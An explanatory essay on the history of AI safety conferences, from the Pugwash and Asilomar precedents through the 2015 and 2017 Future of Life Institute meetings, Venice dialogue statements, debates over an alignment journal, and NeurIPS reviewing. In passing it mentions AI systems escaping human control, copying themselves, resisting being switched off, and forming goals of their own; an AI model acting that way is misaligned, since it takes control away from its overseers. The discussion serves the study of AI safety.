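# Global AI safety conferences and how they differ from machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS

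## What research conferences do and what expert consensus means

Thousands of researchers travel each year to NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data), to present papers that reviewers have selected from a much larger number of submissions. International meetings on AI safety, which have developed since 2015, are far smaller. Their organisers usually choose who attends, sometimes only a few dozen people, and the participants often sign a joint statement at the end. Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists at the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Venice in 2024, agreed on a statement that loss of human control over advanced AI, or its malicious use, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

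An accepted paper is evidence that a few reviewers found it sound and interesting, and a signed statement is evidence that its signatories hold a view. Neither shows what most AI researchers think, though readers can easily take either one that way.

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of very many deaths or lasting damage to society. Plenty of safety work deals with smaller harms, but the small meetings exist mainly because of catastrophic risks. They mostly discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A dedicated safety forum is any recurring meeting whose main subject is AI safety, regardless of who runs it.

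### What a machine-learning conference does for its field

Most of the work of a conference happens beforehand, when authors submit papers and other researchers score them. *Rejoinder* (2026), part of an exchange among statisticians about a reviewing experiment at the large conference ICML, reports that a paper usually gets three to five scores, often on a scale of 1–8 or 1–10, and that the reviewing website OpenReview prominently displays the average. It treats each score as a noisy measurement of the paper's quality. If four reviewers err independently, each with a standard deviation of σ, the error of their average score has a standard deviation of σ/√4, half as much. Averaging does not reduce a prejudice that all four reviewers share, such as one against an unfashionable subject.

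A paper that passes review counts as a publication, which makes the conference an archival venue. In most sciences only journals have that standing. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the magazine Communications of the ACM, wrote in a letter excerpted in *Conferences vs. journals in computing research* (2009) that computing was, as far as he knew, the only scientific community to treat conferences as its main outlet, and that they had been dominant there since the early 1980s. According to Communications of the ACM's *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, people in the field typically judge the quality of research by whether it appeared in a selective, leading conference. Communications of the ACM's *Computer Science Should Stay Young* describes a campaign to get deans to base hiring and promotion on journal papers instead, which implies that conference papers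 already count heavily in those decisions.

It is doubtful that computing came to favour conferences because journals were too slow for a fast-moving field, though this is the common explanation. *On the future of conferences* (2011) summarises an article by Jonathan Grudin, who rejected that cause and traced the shift to new technology and the role of a professional organisation. Mandrioli lists speed as one of the two main arguments for conferences, but still calls the arrangement "seriously flawed, dangerous". In *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, Vrettas and Sanderson analysed citations to more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers and concluded that computer science values conferences more highly than other disciplines do.

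Peer review at machine-learning conferences is under strain. *Position* (2026) proposes a credit system to reward reviewers. It notes that machine learning has grown faster than nearly any other science in volume and visibility, and argues that polite requests will not improve its reviewing. *Position* (2025) argues for a conference track devoted to refutations, noting that conferences sometimes accept and even highlight flawed work and have no official process for correcting it afterwards.

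A research conference judges each paper separately, so two papers that contradict each other can both be accepted, and nobody there has to decide which is right. The programme as a whole therefore does not represent a collective position. People go to read papers, argue, find collaborators and look for jobs.

### Four kinds of meeting

The archival conference is one of four kinds of meeting at which people discuss AI safety. Most large conferences also include one-day themed workshops in their programme, with lighter review and usually no formal publication. Authors can therefore present unfinished work at a workshop and still submit the finished paper to an archival venue. A co-located meeting is a separate event held in the same city and week as a large conference, drawing on people who are already travelling there.

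A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. (Track I is official diplomacy.) The experts can raise ideas that a diplomat could not, because nothing they say or agree to commits anyone. The talks therefore matter only if someone takes the ideas to people with power at home.

Officials take part directly in government summits. The host government decides whom to invite, and the states present may sign a joint statement. Companies and researchers can attend, but they do not draft the statement. Summits can also lead to practical cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks.

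### Five things "expert consensus" can mean

Texts from these meetings often claim consensus. The word can refer to at least five kinds of agreement, which differ in who must consent.

| Form | Who must agree | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Signed consensus statement | The people who sign, as individuals | Dissenters leave their names off, and readers seldom learn who declined |
| Negotiated declaration | Every government that endorses it | Negotiators soften the wording, or a government publicly stays out |
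| Shared research agenda | Its contributors, on which problems deserve work | Rival approaches can sit side by side on the list |
| Scientific assessment | An appointed group of writers | The text can set out the disagreement and the evidence on each side |
| Survey result | Nobody | It appears as a percentage, but people who did not answer disappear |

A declaration usually has no legal force, but its wording tends to be cautious because one reluctant government can hold up a sentence. A research agenda requires less agreement, since two people who disagree about whether AI will escape human control can both want better tests for it. An assessment is a long review of the evidence for governments, so it can include minority views that a one-page statement has no room for. A survey's results depend heavily on the questions and on who is asked.

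Signed statements need the most careful reading because organisers choose whom to invite. If they invite thirty people who already worry about a risk, and all thirty sign, their agreement is almost no evidence of what the field thinks. The signatures can still be informative if the signatories know the technology unusually well, or come from rival countries and have reasons not to sign the same statement. Senior Chinese and Western figures signed the Venice text, which makes it hard to dismiss. But its sentence "Experts agree these AI systems are likely to be developed in the coming decades" is a claim about experts in general, which only something like a survey could support. Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the meeting, went further and called the result the first consensus among leading scientists of East and West on how to regulate AI.

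In the same statement, the signatories ask developers to show that their systems will not cross red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that they say must never be allowed, such as an AI system copying itself without human permission. Agreement on a red line is stronger than agreement that a danger exists, because it can oblige someone to stop.

### Pugwash, 1957

Gardels presents the Venice dialogue as an heir to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) is the fullest scholarly outline of their early years. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test went wrong and exposed a Japanese fishing crew to radioactive fallout, killing one man. The following year, the philosopher Bertrand Russell organised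 a manifesto against nuclear weapons. Eleven people, including Albert Einstein, signed the manifesto, which urged scientists to meet.

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. They came as individuals, not as delegates. A standing committee soon took charge of the invitations. Participants talked in private for three to five days, then published a statement of findings and recommendations for politicians and the public. To save on fares, the organisers held early meetings just before or after big scientific conferences in the same city. Attendance reached 175 in London in 1962 and 223, from 47 countries, in Munich in 1977.

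The Pugwash conferences and their long-serving secretary general, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Accounts of the conferences' influence differ. Gardels calls them influential in achieving the partial ban on nuclear tests (1963), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* describes their part more modestly, as "useful background roles". Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably shifted the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They explain that it is hard to say more because many of the relevant papers remain classified and informal channels are by nature difficult to trace.

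The best case for real influence is the 1972 treaty that limited defences against missiles. If one side could shoot down most of the missiles fired back at it, the other side could no longer deter an attack and would have a reason to build more missiles. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) recount in *Article Review Forum No. 852* that Soviet participants did not accept this reasoning at first, and that their American counterparts worked hard to persuade them. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, credits the scientists with a major part in Moscow's change of position. He gives much of that credit to a smaller US-Soviet study group, first proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference and led on the American side from 1962 by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The big conferences put people in touch, but in his view effective work needed smaller groups that kept meeting.

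Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, adds that people closely involved in the negotiations credited Pugwash by name for both the 1963 and the 1972 treaties. This is good evidence that Pugwash's ideas reached the negotiators, but it doesn't establish whether Soviet leaders would have accepted the limits anyway for their own reasons.

Historians also question how far the participants spoke as individuals. The Chinese government controlled its delegation. American members at times kept in close touch with the White House, and in the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of them to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front. Within Pugwash, according to Evangelista and colleagues, the American and Soviet delegates of the 1960s took nuclear deterrence as their starting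 point, while the Japanese scientists wanted nuclear weapons abolished. A text agreed by American and Soviet scientists could therefore leave out a position that other members held firmly.

### Asilomar, 1975

The other precedent comes from biology. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. By the early 1970s the technique had become easy enough to cause alarm, for instance over gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would introduce genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. The letter also called for an international meeting. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone observed the pause.

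The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) puts attendance at about 150, mostly American scientists, with 16 journalists watching. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) stresses that almost a third came from outside the United States. The participants recommended resuming research under safety rules that grew stricter with the risk, and postponing the most dangerous experiments. *CRISPR as agent* describes these rules as including four levels of physical containment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Companies also followed the guidelines, though they were not required to.

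Asilomar ended in a vote, though people now remember it as a consensus. The organisers expected until the end that no agreement would come, and three eminent biologists, James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the final document. Their opposition did not stop it, because the next decision belonged to a funder, which adopted the rules.

The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known that in 1975. Grace reasonably argues that a small chance of a very large disaster can justify precautions, so a harmless outcome does not by itself prove them foolish. But without a real threat to test the rules, nobody knows how well they would have worked.

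The researchers' motives are also disputed. Berg, quoted in *Trust in Science*, later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans would pause everyone else's research and continue their own. The agenda was also narrow, as the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, Parthasarathy objects that the conference reinforced the idea that only scientists with the relevant expertise should guide the rules, and that physical risk should come first.

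Even the nature of Asilomar's influence is debatable. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its legacy as the model of scientists governing themselves, more than any specific rule. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) examines the local regulations that followed around Boston and finds that they helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there.

Grace wrote the 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to see whether Asilomar was a fair comparison for work on AI risk. The comparison held in some respects, since both groups faced a new kind of danger, argued largely from speculation, and could not safely learn by making the worst mistakes. But the biologists were dealing with experiments already under way, while most AI safety work in 2015 concerned risks fifteen years or more away. Leading figures in biology also ran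 the Asilomar effort, whereas Grace noted that AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk. By 2024 the Venice group included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the group warned in its statement of catastrophic risks that "could arrive at any time".

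## Why separate AI safety meetings were proposed, and the first ones held

A group of AI researchers had themselves met at Asilomar six years before Grace compared AI researchers with the biologists of 1975. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, 19 of whom spent two days at the conference grounds in February 2009. AAAI had asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" in public anxiety about AI and to consider whether research needed guidelines.

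Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel, nearly all of them AI researchers, was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Members still wanted more research on verifying what complex systems will do, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical research could help assess its likelihood. Two subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems, such as privacy, legal liability for a machine's costly mistakes, and computer viruses that could learn about their victims.

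The chairs chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975, but they were careful to limit the comparison. The biologists had met during a moratorium, when their experiments were moving fast, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress disappointing. Six panel members presented highlights of the findings that July in a one-hour session at one of the field's regular conferences, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, according to its programme (IJCAI, 2009).

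### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Opinion had changed by the time Selman next spoke on the subject to a mixed audience. In the January 2015 slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the 2009 panel saw no great urgency and found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Since then, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had come to feel differently, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input, which machines could now do.

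Selman also noted in passing that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This is the strongest reason in the talk to doubt the 2009 verdict. If leading researchers had not foreseen the next five years in their own field, their confidence about the long term was weak evidence.

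The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, organised the meeting at which Selman spoke. About 80 people attended it in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. In *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute described the goal as finding research directions that would help to maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls".

Many of the 11 members of the scientific committee were AI researchers, a group that Grace had complained rarely led efforts on AI risk. The committee included the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, as well as Horvitz and Selman. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who together wrote the standard textbook on AI, were also members. The institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and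 Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supported the meeting.

Economists, lawyers and philosophers attended as well as engineers. So did people who had warned about AI for years from outside the field's mainstream, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elon Musk gave a talk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of a hedge-fund partner and several people from Google who did no research, among them a senior public-policy manager. Google's general counsel sat on the panel about law, so a company that might one day face AI regulation took part in discussing what the law should be.

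The institute admitted no journalists and did not make the meeting public until it was over. It also applied what it called Chatham House Rules. The usual Chatham House Rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it, but the institute's stricter version required the speaker's permission to share any talk or remark. The reason given was candour, which is fair, since a company's chief scientist can hardly speculate about losing control of the company's product with a reporter in the room. By contrast, 16 journalists watched the Asilomar meeting in 1975.

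Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge centre's executive director, called the event a "private conference" in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an article published a month later (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). He also argued that the public needs to be represented in such discussions, but didn't say how a private conference could do this.

Most of the programme consisted of four three-hour sessions, which covered the economic effects of AI, how and when people might build human-level AI, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and law and ethics. One of the four was on catastrophic risk, and the others gave guests with no interest in it reasons to attend. A typical session had a few 20-minute talks and then a panel discussion. Early afternoons were set aside for smaller groups on the beach.

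Selman told the guests that there was "no consensus on what should be done". He compared AI with recombinant DNA research, where experiments posed an immediate risk and physical containment reduced it, and a ban on AI work looked unpromising by comparison. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, since face recognition already existed and self-driving cars also needed autonomy. He preferred to seek agreement on safeguards inside AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors a running system.

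The meeting's outcome fits this diagnosis. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, the organisers published an open letter shortly afterwards calling for more research on making AI robust and beneficial. The only broad consensus it stated was that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would probably grow. A longer document, drafted with the guests' input, accompanied the letter and described the technical, legal and economic problems that deserved work. This was a shared research agenda, in the terms set out earlier, and someone who thought an intelligence explosion absurd could sign the letter without embarrassment.

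Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for starting early. He wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but that the time was needed because the problems would get harder the longer people waited. The Future of Life Institute followed the first open letter with research grants and, later in 2015, a second open letter, on autonomous weapons. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that tens of thousands of people signed and supported the two letters.

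### Asilomar, January 2017

Two years later the institute took about twice as many people to Asilomar. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes two back-to-back events, a two-day workshop for the 2015 grant winners and a two-and-a-half-day conference for everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only" and gives their purpose as better coordination and collective thinking among experts.

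The workshop most resembled an ordinary research conference. About 25 grant winners gave talks. Russell and four others spoke about value learning, in which an AI system works out what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. Other talks covered the mathematical verification of AI systems, ways for a system to recognise its own uncertainty, and governance. The grant winners included Grace and Moshe Vardi, the editor who had remarked on computing's peculiar attachment to conferences. One panel of five considered what could go wrong with highly capable AI and how to avoid it.

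The guest list for the two events names more than 150 people, and the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) show the range of people invited. The guests included Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a research scientist there and later the head of its rival Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio and Nicolas Berggruen also attended. Seven years later, Bengio would sign the Venice statement and Berggruen's institute would host the Venice meeting. Other guests were Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who studied discrimination by data-driven systems, Irakli Beridze of the United Nations, who had worked for the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

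The attribution rule had a new name, "FrieNDA", a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement). The organisers would publish a talk only if the speaker approved. Most speakers evidently did, since Conn expected to post nearly everything. Anyone can watch Musk, Bostrom and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis discuss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on the main panel, but there is no such public record of the breakout groups.

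The most useful account by a guest is *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), in which the blogger Scott Alexander calls the conference in part a "coming-out party" for AI safety research. One popular talk was about breaking the taboo on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret because he was afraid of his professor, and later learned that the professor was also studying it in secret.

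The story illustrates a serious reason for holding a separate meeting. When people hide a view because they think their colleagues would disapprove, it looks to each of them as if nobody else in the field holds it. Publishing another paper may not change that. A meeting does help, because everyone can see prestigious colleagues applaud and knows that the others have seen it too. Alexander thought the organisers had arranged the programme with some cunning for this purpose, placing an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on jobs, law and weapons so that guests could say they had come for the other sessions.

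The same effect can make people believe in an agreement that doesn't exist. Alexander wrote that the conference did a great job of making everyone believe that everyone valued the research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Many of the famous researchers present were publicly sceptical of superintelligence, but an observer who saw them in the audience during the applause could easily have assumed they had changed their minds.

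Two discussions he describes are better reasons for meeting early. One was about AI systems that treat a reward as information about what people want, instead of as the thing to maximise. Such a system has less reason to resist being switched off, because the person doing it may understand human values better than it does. The technical people thought the idea was possible, but said it would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning (training by reward) from scratch. That is far easier to do before a field has built everything on the older design.

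The other discussion was about races to build very powerful AI systems. If two teams are equally close and the first to finish gains a great deal, both will be tempted to skip safety testing. Cooperation between countries would help, but Alexander noted that the guests, who were mostly American and European, realised they lacked similar contacts in China and Russia. He asked Chinese and Russian AI scientists to get in touch with him. Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists later filled part of this gap.

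### How the organisers arrived at 23 principles

The organisers also wanted a text. They say in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that the purpose of the conference was to find the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". They worked towards it in stages:

1. Before the conference, they read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it.
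2. They looked for overlaps in the list and condensed it into a set of draft principles.
3. They surveyed the invited guests, who suggested improvements and further principles, and revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised draft. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases produced competing versions of the same one.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle.
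6. They kept those that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23.

Some of the small groups argued much more than others. Alexander considered most of the drafts "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people argue about them. At Alexander's table, a Harvard professor calmly led the group to answers that seemed obviously right in hindsight. Alexander's partner reported that people at other tables nearly came to blows.

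The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Some are very general, such as that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Others are more specific. Principle 5 is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Principle 18 is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Principle 22 is that there should be strict control of AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

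None of the principles is a red line in the sense used earlier, because none specifies a point at which a developer must stop. Principle 21, on catastrophic risks, calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". How much effort this requires depends on the impact a person expects, so someone who expects almost none can sincerely agree and do almost nothing.

Two signatories' comments on principle 19 show the same thing. The principle reads, in part, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions" about the upper limits of AI's capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered by what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He regarded that idea as a distraction from job losses and from terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University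 of Louisville took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and to prepare for that. The institute deserves credit for publishing Weld's reservation, since signed statements seldom come with any.

### What 90 per cent of the guests can show

The 90% threshold applied to each principle separately, so all 23 could have passed even if no one in the room accepted the whole list. If all 157 people on the guest list answered the final survey, a principle needed 142 supporters and could pass with as many as 15 people rejecting it. Across 23 principles, that allows 345 rejections, more than two per guest.

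The procedure required at least 90% support for each principle, which doesn't show that 90% of participants backed all 23 Asilomar principles as a package. If each principle had exactly 90% support and objections to different principles were unrelated, only about 9% of participants (0.9^23) would have accepted them all. The real share was surely higher. Support for many principles was probably well above the minimum, and a participant who objected to one principle about superintelligence would tend to object to the others, which concentrates the objections in fewer people.

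The threshold also removed any proposal on which the guests were seriously divided. When the survey included several versions of a principle, the wording that drew the fewest objections had the best chance of being adopted. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but a poor way to find out what people think about the hardest questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether anyone should slow down, because a proposal with 60% support and one with 5% would both be left out of the final text.

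The guests were also there by invitation, so the 90% figure does not estimate support across the AI field. The result is still more informative than a letter signed only by people who already agree, because the guests included well-known sceptics and the heads of competing laboratories. It is good evidence that in early 2017 prominent AI researchers could endorse a mention of catastrophic or existential risk in writing without thinking it ridiculous. By contrast, a panel of comparable standing had recommended in 2009 that the public be told not to worry.

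Anyone could sign afterwards. The institute's page shows 5,720 signatures, and a breakdown of 3,542 of them includes 1,200 from AI and robotics researchers.

In the January 2017 newsletter, the organisers said only that they hoped the principles would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and aspirational goals. The institute now calls them one of the most influential sets of their kind, which may be right, but it is judging its own work. The claim is hard to support for Principle 5, which calls on AI developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all attended the meeting, and the companies they went on to lead are among the fiercest competitors in AI.

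### The case for a journal or conference of their own

The institute held a third meeting in Puerto Rico in 2019. By then its conferences had brought safety researchers money, attention and contact with famous people, but had not given them anywhere to publish. This was a practical problem for anyone who hoped for an academic career, because hiring in computing depends heavily on papers at selective conferences.

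*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* appeared in January 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The essay proposed founding a journal and gave two examples of work that is hard to get into the established conferences: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how training could produce a system with goals of its own, and *Logical Induction*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. According to the essay, an alignment paper accepted at NeurIPS would probably receive useful reviews, but the reviewers would be unlikely to focus on alignment, and a paper posted only online might get no deep criticism.

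The proposed journal would have had an editor from each large alignment group, and each paper would have had at least one reviewer from a different part of the field. Authors would have had to explain why their work helped to align AI and, in a separate document, whether publishing it could do harm. Reviews would have been public and signed. The essay argues that anonymity fails anyway in a small field, where people recognise each other's work and even each other's objections. It acknowledges that reviewers who sign their names might go easy on their friends.

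Others in the same online circles argued for a full conference on the model of NeurIPS. They said that academics who want to work purely on safety often have to present their work as something else, such as a way to improve a system's performance, to get it accepted. A safety conference would remove that need. Because its authors would share the concrete aim of reducing the risk from powerful AI, it could also reward things that other conferences undervalue. Reviewers could put correct and reproducible results ahead of novelty, accept blog posts or working code, and ask for a plausible explanation of how each piece of work improves safety. Supporters also expected an established conference to raise the field's status and give scattered researchers one obvious place to meet.

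### Isolation, prestige and groupthink

Most of the experienced people who replied opposed the idea, at least for the time being. They worried mainly about isolation. Safety researchers were already publishing some of their work at the best conferences, where other machine-learning researchers could come across it. If that work moved to its own venue, fewer outsiders would read it, including the people who build AI systems, who were the most important readers to reach. David, a commenter on the journal essay, added that publishing in narrow journals does little for an academic's standing, so a safety journal might hurt the careers of the researchers it was meant to help.

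A commenter named Ryan gave the most detailed version of the argument about prestige, which was that a venue exists mainly to certify the quality of work and can do so only if people already respect it. On this view, acceptance at NeurIPS helps a researcher with a hiring committee, while acceptance at a new safety journal would not help and could even hurt. Another commenter had heard that some safety researchers assumed a paper in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) was "probably not worth reading", and that others advised sending work there only after a "real conference" had rejected it.

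Ryan also thought the established conferences were becoming more open to safety work. Several had introduced keywords for AI safety, which direct papers to suitable reviewers. About ten safety papers had appeared at such venues in the previous year. Their authors would review under the same keyword the next year, making the reviewing more sympathetic. Theoretical work remained very hard to publish, and researchers faced some pressure to write more conventional papers. Ryan called this "an acceptable cost for being in a high-prestige field".

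Both supporters and opponents of separate meetings raised the problem of groupthink. Supporters hoped that formal review would reduce it, since much alignment research received its only serious criticism in private documents shared among acquaintances. One sceptic, answering a similar proposal for an academic safety journal, called better peer review a mirage. The sceptic has the stronger case here, because averaging review scores doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, and reviewers from a small community with a common purpose will share more assumptions than most. Special
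ists may never ask why anyone should believe in the problem at all, while a NeurIPS reviewer might, even if the question is irritating.

One commenter raised a stranger objection, that many of the researchers had picked their subjects because they thought universities neglected them. Once a subject gains academic prestige, the commenter argued, these researchers and their funders tend to move on to a more neglected one, so a journal meant to confer prestige on their work would always lag behind it. This seems too clever. A subject can lack prestige and still benefit from careful criticism, and people who stay in it after the pioneers leave will need jobs. An older proposal for an open-access safety journal, *Idea*, had listed a simpler objection, that papers posted online without review were good enough and readers could judge them for themselves. Expert readers can, but it is doubtful that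 others can.

Supporters had two good replies to the concern about isolation. The first was that NeurIPS accepts papers already presented at a venue without official proceedings, as long as that venue allows it too. Researchers could therefore present a paper at a safety conference of this kind in spring and submit it to NeurIPS afterwards. The second was that an alignment journal could accept extended versions of NeurIPS papers, since computer scientists normally post a paper online, present it at a conference and sometimes publish a longer version in a journal. David, though opposed, suggested that any such journal should be an overlay, which reviews and lists papers that are already online elsewhere.

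These replies work, but they give up part of the original case. A conference without proceedings can offer discussion, specialist criticism and a meeting point, but not a publication, so it doesn't improve the job prospects of an academic whose work NeurIPS would never accept. Only an archival venue would do that, and an archival conference again makes researchers choose between safety specialists and the mainstream.

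How much this mattered in 2021 depended on how much good work was being shut out. Ryan guessed about two excellent papers a year, which would hardly fill one issue of a journal. But that guess covers only papers that people had written, and researchers tend to avoid the kinds of work they know nobody will publish. On the evidence available at the time, waiting was probably right for experimental research, which NeurIPS was starting to accept, but much harder to justify for theory.

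### Predictions that later events can test

Ryan expected the balance to change in one and a half to three years, between mid-2022 and early 2024, and named the signs to look for:

- The field would publish three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference (the study of how to establish causes from data) did at the time.
- About six suitable tenured professors would want to edit the journal, half of them strongly committed to safety and working at top-ten universities, and the rest mostly sympathetic and widely cited.
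- More than 20 excellent papers a year would fail to get into the leading venues.
- There would be more than a 20% chance that some other group would start a worse journal within three years.

People arguing on forums rarely write down what would change their minds. Most of these conditions can be checked, though people could disagree about what counts as "excellent".

If the optimists about mainstream conferences were right, safety papers should have become steadily easier to publish there. AAAI's later decision to open a track for alignment papers is some evidence for their view. If the warnings about low prestige and isolation were right, authors will send a new safety conference only papers that NeurIPS has rejected, and few people from outside the field will attend. Both warnings can now be tested against the conference run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

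In early 2026 a group of researchers announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment. It would focus at first on foundational research, which they said the conferences still served poorly. They plan to pay reviewers and to publish each accepted paper with a short guide in which its reviewers explain what it contributes and where readers should be cautious. The announcement is some evidence that, for theoretical work, the gap described in the 2021 essay lasted at least two years beyond Ryan's window, even as the mainstream conferences made more room for other kinds of safety research.

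## NeurIPS: who attends, how work is chosen and where safety fits

The researchers who opposed a separate safety journal in 2021 expected the big machine-learning conferences to include more safety work. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a good test of that prediction. It began in 1987, and its fortieth conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller official sites opening in Atlanta and Paris three days later.

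### Size and selectivity

About 80 people met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to discuss the future of AI. NeurIPS drew 3,852 that December, and its attendance has grown almost sevenfold since. In a fact sheet on the 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) reports about 26,382 registrants, with about 24,500 in San Diego, 463 at a second site in Mexico City and 2,366 online. These add up to 27,329, more than the total, so either the San Diego estimate is too high or some people were counted in more than one group.

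Authors submitted 21,575 valid papers to the main track in 2025, and the organisers accepted 5,290. (A track is a stream of submissions with its own rules.) According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the acceptance rate of 24.52% was on par with previous years. The organisers chose only 87 papers for talks. Authors usually present their work as a poster, standing beside a large printed summary and answering questions.

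NeurIPS (2026) announced 13 invited speakers for its 2026 conference and 19 tutorials, which it selected from 62 proposals. The invited talks cover the foundations of machine learning, the use of AI in science and mathematics, and the ethical, social and environmental effects of AI. Safety could come up under the last theme, but it is not a theme of its own.

### From submission to poster

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 6 May for submitting full papers and 24 September for notifying authors of decisions. A long handbook by NeurIPS (2026) explains what happens between those dates.

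A paper has at most nine pages of main text and leaves out the authors' names. Authors choose a contribution type, which determines the standard reviewers use. Speculative safety research might fit the type for high-risk ideas with preliminary results, though the organisers warn that they expect a lot from such papers.

Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to review. The system excludes them from reviewing work by relatives, PhD supervisors, co-authors from the past three years, and people at institutions where they have recently worked. These rules are sensible, but they cause more difficulty in a small field than in a large one. If only thirty people understand a line of alignment theory and half of them have worked together, the best-qualified reviewers may be ineligible.

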